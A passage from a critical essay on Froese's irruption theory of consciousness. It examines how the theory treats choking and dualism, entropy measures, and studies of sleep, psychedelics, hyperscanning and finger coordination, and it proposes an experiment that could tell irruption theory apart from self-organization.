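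The prediction about skilled movement also depends on Froese's expectation that experience and bodily variability change in opposite directions. When the mind affects the body, he expects bodily variability to rise and experience to narrow, as when someone becomes lost in what they are doing. When the body affects the mind, he expects bodily variability to fall and new feeling to enter experience suddenly. In *Probing the "Black Box" of Consciousness*, he told the psychiatrist Grant Brenner about Varela's example of a man on a relaxed stroll who reaches into his pocket and finds his wallet missing.

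An athlete in full flow should therefore move fluidly and variably, with little self-awareness. If she starts to monitor her movements, her awareness should increase and her movements should become less fluid and varied. Too much monitoring leads to "choking", the collapse of a practised skill under pressure. Sports psychologists already attribute choking to attention to the separate steps of a movement, which interferes with a routine that runs better without it. Their explanation predicts the same collapse without assuming a transaction between mind and matter. Froese's distinctive prediction is that the athlete's bodily processes lose variability as she chokes.

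Froese has explained choking in conflicting ways. In 2024 he attributed it to too little irruption into the body, but in the interview with Brenner he attributes it to too much. He says there that mental effort increases irruptions, which inject noise into the body, and that the same effect occurs in choking.

### Can results count against it?

A theory can predict both rises and falls in entropy and still be refutable, as long as it settles beforehand which to expect. Froese's general rule does this, with rises for action and falls for perception. The difficulty is that almost everything people do involves both. If the two effects simply add up, then

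change in entropy = irruption − absorption + change from ordinary physical causes

and an experimenter measures only the left-hand side. Even if ordinary causes contribute nothing, a rise of 0.2 bits could mean 0.2 bits of irruption and no absorption, or 0.7 bits of irruption and 0.5 of absorption.

A good test would separate conscious experience from action and decision. Volunteers could look at a blotchy picture, with no button to press, until they suddenly recognise a dog in it. Froese told Brenner that absorption happens when a person thinks "now I see it", so variability should drop at that moment. But in the interview with Koroma he suggested that consciously seeing an image might increase the dimensionality of brain activity, because the image can call up memories and open "a whole mental world" that shapes the neural response. The theory could then fit either result. The experiment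 is worth running only if Froese specifies in advance how much memory will contribute, and when.

### Is it dualism?

Froese said in 2024 that mind and matter "are one, but they are not the same". He told Koroma that his view is neither physicalist nor idealist, but Closer to Truth files it under materialism, in a subcategory for embodied and enactive theories. Feehly suggests that Froese's distinction between mind and matter is epistemological, meaning that it concerns how we relate to one reality rather than what that reality is made of.

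In the 2024 article, Froese writes of accepting "both ontologies", mental and physical, and of an "irreducible ontological specificity" on each side. This doesn't fit well with materialism, because materialists think that the mind is physical and Froese denies that it can be reduced to anything physical. Nor does it fit well with the view that the distinction is only epistemological. On that view, a wish and a brain process could be one event under two descriptions, and there would be nothing for either to absorb from the other.

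Cea observes that Froese doesn't call himself a substance dualist or a property dualist, yet treats motivations as a part of nature "in addition to its materiality". The nearest standard label is probably interactive property dualism, the view that one world contains two irreducible kinds of property that affect each other. Froese insists that both kinds belong to nature, which is compatible with this view. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, has called his own position naturalistic dualism.

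Some of Froese's remarks to Levin go further. He describes his view as "separating mind and matter a little bit" and suggests that in some cases of dementia the mind might still be almost intact but unable to express itself through a failing brain. When Levin brings up reports of people with severe dementia who become lucid shortly before death, Froese says that a slight gap between mind and brain would make sense of them. A mind that stays whole while its brain deteriorates sounds much like the separate mind he rejects, but he offers the idea as speculation, and the theory doesn't require it.

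### The referees

The journal published two referee reports on the 2024 article along with Froese's replies. The first referee called the article excellent and suggested comparing it with the uncertainty principle in physics. Froese answered that he didn't want to appear to be offering another quantum theory of consciousness, although he ends the article by proposing absorption as a new starting point for the measurement problem in quantum physics.

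The second referee was much less impressed, calling the approach a "rather transparent end-run" around the scientific part of cognitive science. Froese replied that he had no wish to ignore naturalism. He accepts physicalism as valid but incomplete, and thinks this incompleteness should be detectable as a change in the lowest uncertainty that measurement can reach. He rewrote the introduction to make this clearer.

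The same referee liked the general idea of irruption but interpreted it as emerging from interactions between neurons and as compatible with naturalism, a view close to the one Froese set out to replace.

The referee also complained that the article contained no model of how irruption works and no information-theoretic formalization, a surprising omission in a journal called *Entropy*. Froese conceded that he had no model but said that at least three groups were developing them. He defended his concepts as rigorous enough to guide research and said that the mathematics was coming. The complaint was fair, because without a formula for absorption, nobody can say how much variability a given experience should remove, or distinguish that loss from the loss that occurs when neurons synchronize for any of many ordinary reasons.

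## Can irruption be measured, and what does the evidence show?

Froese does not yet have a formula for irruption or absorption, but he has a standard that he thinks any theory of the mind should meet.

### The Participation Criterion

Froese and colleagues call this standard the Participation Criterion. It says that if a behaviour is "end-directed", their term for aimed at something, then "in principle, it is distinguishable by measurement from one without end-directedness". They credit Stephen Esser with the underlying complaint that in many theories the presence of a purpose looks exactly like its absence.

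They also require a measurable difference that physiology doesn't already explain in its own terms. Suppose a scanner shows a pattern in Sid's brain when, and only when, he wants to climb the hill. His wish then makes a measurable difference. But if ordinary interactions between neurons explain the pattern and everything it does, a theory that equates the wish with the pattern still fails the criterion. An identity theorist will reject this extra requirement for the same reason they reject Froese's complaint about order parameters.

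Froese and colleagues use the criterion against Rod Swenson's "law of maximum entropy production", which holds that a system takes whichever available path uses up energy differences fastest. Swenson treats this tendency as the source of all striving, in both living and nonliving things. Froese and colleagues object, as they do to Deacon's autogen, that the purpose then adds nothing. They also point out that an organism that always ran down its energy as fast as possible would soon die.

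*Quantifying What Is Efficacious Yet Not Observable* extends the criterion to every theory of mind and brain. In it, Froese also proposes that context-dependent "noise" in the brain is "a key signature of the intentional mind at work". The context matters because equipment noise should be about the same whether or not someone is trying to do something, so noise that rises when people try is a better candidate for irruption. But muscle tension and heart rate also rise when people try, and scalp electrodes pick up muscle activity.

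Froese and colleagues would appeal to purpose only as a last resort, for differences whose immediate physiological cause "is absent or at least has not been observed". This criterion is too loose, because a cause that nobody has observed may still exist.

### What entropy leaves open

High entropy doesn't even show that a signal is unpredictable. A signal that cycles through four states in a fixed order, spending a quarter of its time in each, has an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four states. But anyone who knows the current state can predict the next one, so the *entropy rate*, the average uncertainty about the next state given all the earlier ones, is 0 bits.

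A high entropy rate may reflect only what the observer doesn't know. A pseudo-random number generator can produce 0s and 1s that seem to have an entropy rate of 1 bit per digit, but someone who knows the program and its starting number can predict them all. Similarly, activity in one brain region may look random until researchers also record the region that drives it.

An irruption would have to be unpredictable even to someone who had recorded everything physical. If X is the next state of a signal and the upright bar means "given", then

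H(X | the signal's past) ≥ H(X | the whole physical past)

because extra knowledge never raises average uncertainty. Experimenters estimate something like the left side. Irruption belongs to the right side, along with any quantum chance that would be there without a mind. Suppose the left side rises from 0.6 to 0.8 bits when someone starts a task. Unrecorded physical causes could account for the whole rise.

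Froese's choice of measure has also changed. *Making mind matter with irruption theory* (Froese, Karelin and Ikegami), an earlier draft of the paper on the criterion, predicted that end-directed behaviour speeds up entropy *production*. The March 2025 version instead predicts a higher entropy *rate*. The two quantities can move in opposite directions, despite their similar names.

Entropy production measures how irreversible a process is, or how easily someone could tell whether a film of it was running forwards or backwards. Suppose the four-state signal steps forwards 90% of the time and backwards 10% of the time. Its entropy rate is about 0.47 bits per step, and its entropy production is (0.9 − 0.1) × log2(0.9/0.1), or about 2.5 bits per step. If added noise makes steps in both directions equally likely, the entropy rate rises to 1 bit per step, but entropy production falls to 0 because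 the film looks the same either way.

This matters because the 2025 version still cites a study of entropy production as support. In that 2021 study, Christopher Lynn and colleagues found that brain activity was less reversible during mental tasks than at rest. *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction* adds that the difference was especially large for tasks involving movement, rewards and decisions, or relations between things people saw. The pattern does track something like effort. But a less reversible brain may be a more predictable one, so the finding doesn't show the rise in unpredictability that irruption theory needs.

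### Sleep, psychedelics and effort

Studies of signal diversity come closer. Michael Schartner and colleagues used a measure called Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when a recording repeats the same patterns. They found that recordings from electrodes inside the brain were less diverse during non-REM sleep than during wakefulness, and that magnetic recordings from outside the head were more diverse than normal after doses of ketamine, LSD or psilocybin.

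Froese counted both findings as support in 2023, assuming that a person's level of consciousness sets a minimum for how motivated their activity is. That assumption is doubtful for psychedelics, since someone who has taken LSD may lie still and listen to music. In the interview by Froese and Koroma, Froese answers that psychedelic experiences are more challenging and so usually take more mental effort. But he also suggests that the drugs loosen up the brain and make irruptions easier. If the drugs do the loosening, at least some of the extra diversity has a chemical cause.

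He also cited research on perception. In one experiment, people listened for barely audible sounds, and their brain activity varied more in a way the experimenters interpreted as a signature of conscious processing. In another, neural entropy rose when people had to track more features of what they saw. Froese attributes both results to greater motivational involvement. That is plausible, but tracking more features also gives the brain more to process, which could make its activity more varied regardless of motivation. The listening result is also hard to reconcile with his later theory, in which absorption should reduce variability when a sound enters awareness.

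Froese recognized part of this problem in 2024. He warned that researchers who treat diverse brain activity as a sign of awareness may be confusing awareness with the agency it makes possible. His warning also weakens his earlier evidence, because sleep and psychedelics alter both awareness and agency.

Froese told Koroma that research on the anaesthetic propofol might separate effort from awareness. Gonzalo Boncompte and colleagues gave people propofol while they worked on a mental task. By Froese's account, brain activity became less complex in people who lost consciousness and stopped doing the task properly. In people who kept doing the task while close to unconsciousness, it was more complex than when they were fully awake. Froese concludes that complexity may track effort rather than awareness.

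This study is the most useful he cites because effort and awareness presumably moved in opposite directions. However, light doses of propofol can excite the brain before heavier doses sedate it, so the drug itself could have raised complexity. Comparing people on the same dose with and without a task would help settle whether it did.

The measures also have technical limits. A 2025 review, *Entropy and Complexity Tools Across Scales in Neuroscience*, warns that most complexity measures need long, continuous recordings and that applying them to many brain regions increases the risk of false positives. Froese expects irruptions to come in bursts, which would be hard to detect with a measure that needs a long recording.

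### Two brains at once

In 2024 Froese, Loh and Putri applied the theory to social interaction. Researchers in this field record the electrical activity of two people's brains at the same time, a method called hyperscanning. Most expect the brains to synchronize more as the people become more engaged with each other, but results have been mixed. Froese and his co-authors suggest that personal involvement makes each person's brain activity less orderly, which reduces synchrony between the two. They predict that synchrony will vary over time with involvement and will be lower on average when people are more involved.

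Some earlier findings fit irruption theory. In a 2023 study of piano duets, synchrony between the players' brains was relatively high when one of them unexpectedly broke away, and lower while they worked to get back together. Froese's group links the drop to the players' motivation to realign. A simpler possibility is that two people correcting a mistake do different things at different moments.

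The group also ran a simulation with Kuramoto oscillators, which are simple mathematical rhythms that pull on one another. In general form,

speed of θ_i = ω_i + Σ K_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i)

where θ_i is the position of oscillator i in its cycle, ω_i is the speed it would keep on its own, and K_ij is how strongly oscillator j pulls on it. Each simulated brain had 10 oscillators, with a coupling strength of 1 inside a brain and 0.5 between brains. In one condition the natural frequencies ranged from 39 to 41, and in the other from 30 to 50. The researchers ran each condition 1,000 times. With the wider range, the average correlation between the brains dropped from 0.32 to 0.045, and the correlation within each brain fell by more than half.

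The simulation illustrates the idea but can't test it, because the modellers put in the disorder themselves. Oscillators with very different natural frequencies are hard to synchronise, whatever made them different, and nothing in the simulation represents a motive. The standard Kuramoto model is also deterministic, so a wider range of frequencies makes the oscillators more varied but not unpredictable in principle. Froese and his co-authors acknowledge that irregular activity might represent irruptions better, and call the simulation "only the most minimal proof of concept".

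Froese's group has since built a device that lets two people sense each other through touch while 64 electrodes on each person's head record brain activity. According to OIST, results so far suggest that involvement may briefly desynchronize the two brains. But OIST cites the 2024 article for this, which contains the simulation and no new recordings. OIST also reports, without citing a paper, that joint engagement appears in the amplitude of brain activity, which rises and falls together in the two people, and not in its phase, or timing. If that is confirmed, it will show a new kind of coordination but won't confirm the prediction of lower synchrony.

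### Holding on to an unstable rhythm

The most direct experiment on intention and noise comes from outside Froese's group. In *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*, Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026) asked people to move their index fingers back and forth in time with a metronome. The fingers either mirrored each other (in-phase) or moved in parallel, like windscreen wipers (anti-phase). Both patterns are easy at low speed, but as the speed increases, many people switch from anti-phase to in-phase without meaning to.

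The metronome sped up from 1 to 3 beats per second. In "let go" trials, participants allowed the anti-phase pattern to change if it started to, and in "hold on" trials they tried to keep it. The researchers excluded two of the ten participants, one for not following the metronome and one for an unclear signal. Three of the other eight never slipped out of the pattern even when told to let go, which left five for the main comparison. When these five tried to hold on, three kept the pattern and two only delayed the slip.

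The researchers measured how much the timing between the fingers varied. The table gives the average standard deviations in radians for those five people.

| Starting pattern and speed | Let go | Hold on |
|---|---|---|
| In-phase, slow | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| In-phase, fast | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Anti-phase, slow | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Anti-phase, fast | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The rise from 0.60 to 0.92 is not clear evidence of an effect of intention, because the two values come from different movements. By the time the metronome was fast, everyone in the let-go trials had slipped into the easier in-phase pattern. The 0.92 also includes the two people who could not keep the anti-phase pattern to the end. In the other rows, where people mostly performed the same pattern under both instructions, trying to hold on made almost no difference.

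Practice or tiredness could also have contributed to the results, because everyone let go first and held on later. The trials followed this order because people in a pilot study who started by holding on found it extremely hard to let go afterwards. The reported degrees of freedom imply that the statistical tests treated repeated measurements from the same five people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

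To find out whether intention had added noise, Dechaux and colleagues used the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model. It treats the timing between the fingers as a ball in a landscape with a valley for each stable pattern, while random pushes jostle the ball. When someone intends to hold the anti-phase pattern, the pull of each valley is

- towards anti-phase: 4b − a + c
- towards in-phase: 4b + a − c

Here a and b describe the body's own tendencies, and c is the strength of the intention. As the fingers speed up, b shrinks relative to a. Without any intention, the anti-phase valley disappears once 4b is no larger than a. The researchers then used the measured variability to estimate a stability coefficient,

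k = √(pull ÷ noise)

The average k was 1.77 just before the slip in the let-go trials, and 1.20 at the speeds just after that point in the hold-on trials. The model predicts that, without intention, fingers with such a low k will very probably slip. Since people were holding on, Dechaux and colleagues infer that c was large. A large c increases the pull, so they conclude that k could be low only because the noise had also grown.

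But most of a strong intention may go into cancelling the body's own tendency, leaving only a weak pull. With a fixed at 1, the pull towards anti-phase before the slip is 1 if b is 0.5 and c is 0. At a higher speed, if b is 0.05 and c is 1.26, the pull towards anti-phase is 0.2 − 1 + 1.26 = 0.46. The pull towards in-phase is 0.2 + 1 − 1.26 = −0.06. Because this is negative, in-phase is no longer stable, and the fingers can settle only in anti-phase. If the noise hasn't changed, k falls from 1.77 to 1.77 × √0.46 = 1.20, so the model can produce the reported drop without any extra noise. Dechaux and colleagues do say that other modelling choices might lead to other conclusions.

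Even if the noise did grow, both irruption theory and self-organization could explain it. Froese could attribute the growth to irruptions produced by people's effort. Dechaux and colleagues, who do not cite him, attribute it to self-organization. In their account, fast processes inside the body constantly disturb the slower overall pattern. An intention that opposes the body's drift towards a stable pattern keeps the system far from equilibrium, and the system's fluctuations increase. Neither account includes a prediction of how large the increase should be, so its size can't be used to choose between them.

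Other parts of the result are harder for Froese to explain. Intending to hold a pattern helped people keep their fingers in it. If intentions only loosen what the body is doing, trying to hold an unstable pattern should make it break down sooner. Froese would have to say that hearing the instruction attuned the body to hold the pattern, and that the intention itself added only variability. He would also have to explain why holding the in-phase pattern added no variability, although that was motivated too. He could answer that it took little effort, but then his hypothesis should be about effort, not motivation in general.

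### A test that could separate the two accounts

A better experiment would vary how much people care while keeping the movement the same. Researchers could find the speed at which each person slips out of the anti-phase pattern, then run every trial slightly below it, with everyone trying to hold the pattern. On half of the trials, chosen at random, success would earn money for a charity the participant cares about. Since nobody would have to let the pattern go, the researchers could mix the trials freely. They would record brain activity, muscle tension and heart rate along with finger movements.

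Dechaux and colleagues link extra fluctuations to a conflict between the intention and the body's tendencies. This conflict hardly changes at a fixed speed, so on their account caring more should add little noise, except through physical changes such as tenser muscles. Froese's hypothesis implies that caring more makes the movement less predictable even after researchers allow for those changes. Unless he names in advance the smallest increase he expects, he could explain any null result by saying the irruptions were too small to detect.

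The researchers could then check whether knowing about the charity money helps them predict how much the finger movements will vary, once they have used all the physical recordings. If it doesn't, the result counts against Froese. If it does, he gains some support, but the question stays open because the recordings may have missed something. As the recordings improve, the advantage of knowing about the money should shrink towards zero if self-organization is the whole explanation, but level off above zero if Froese is right.
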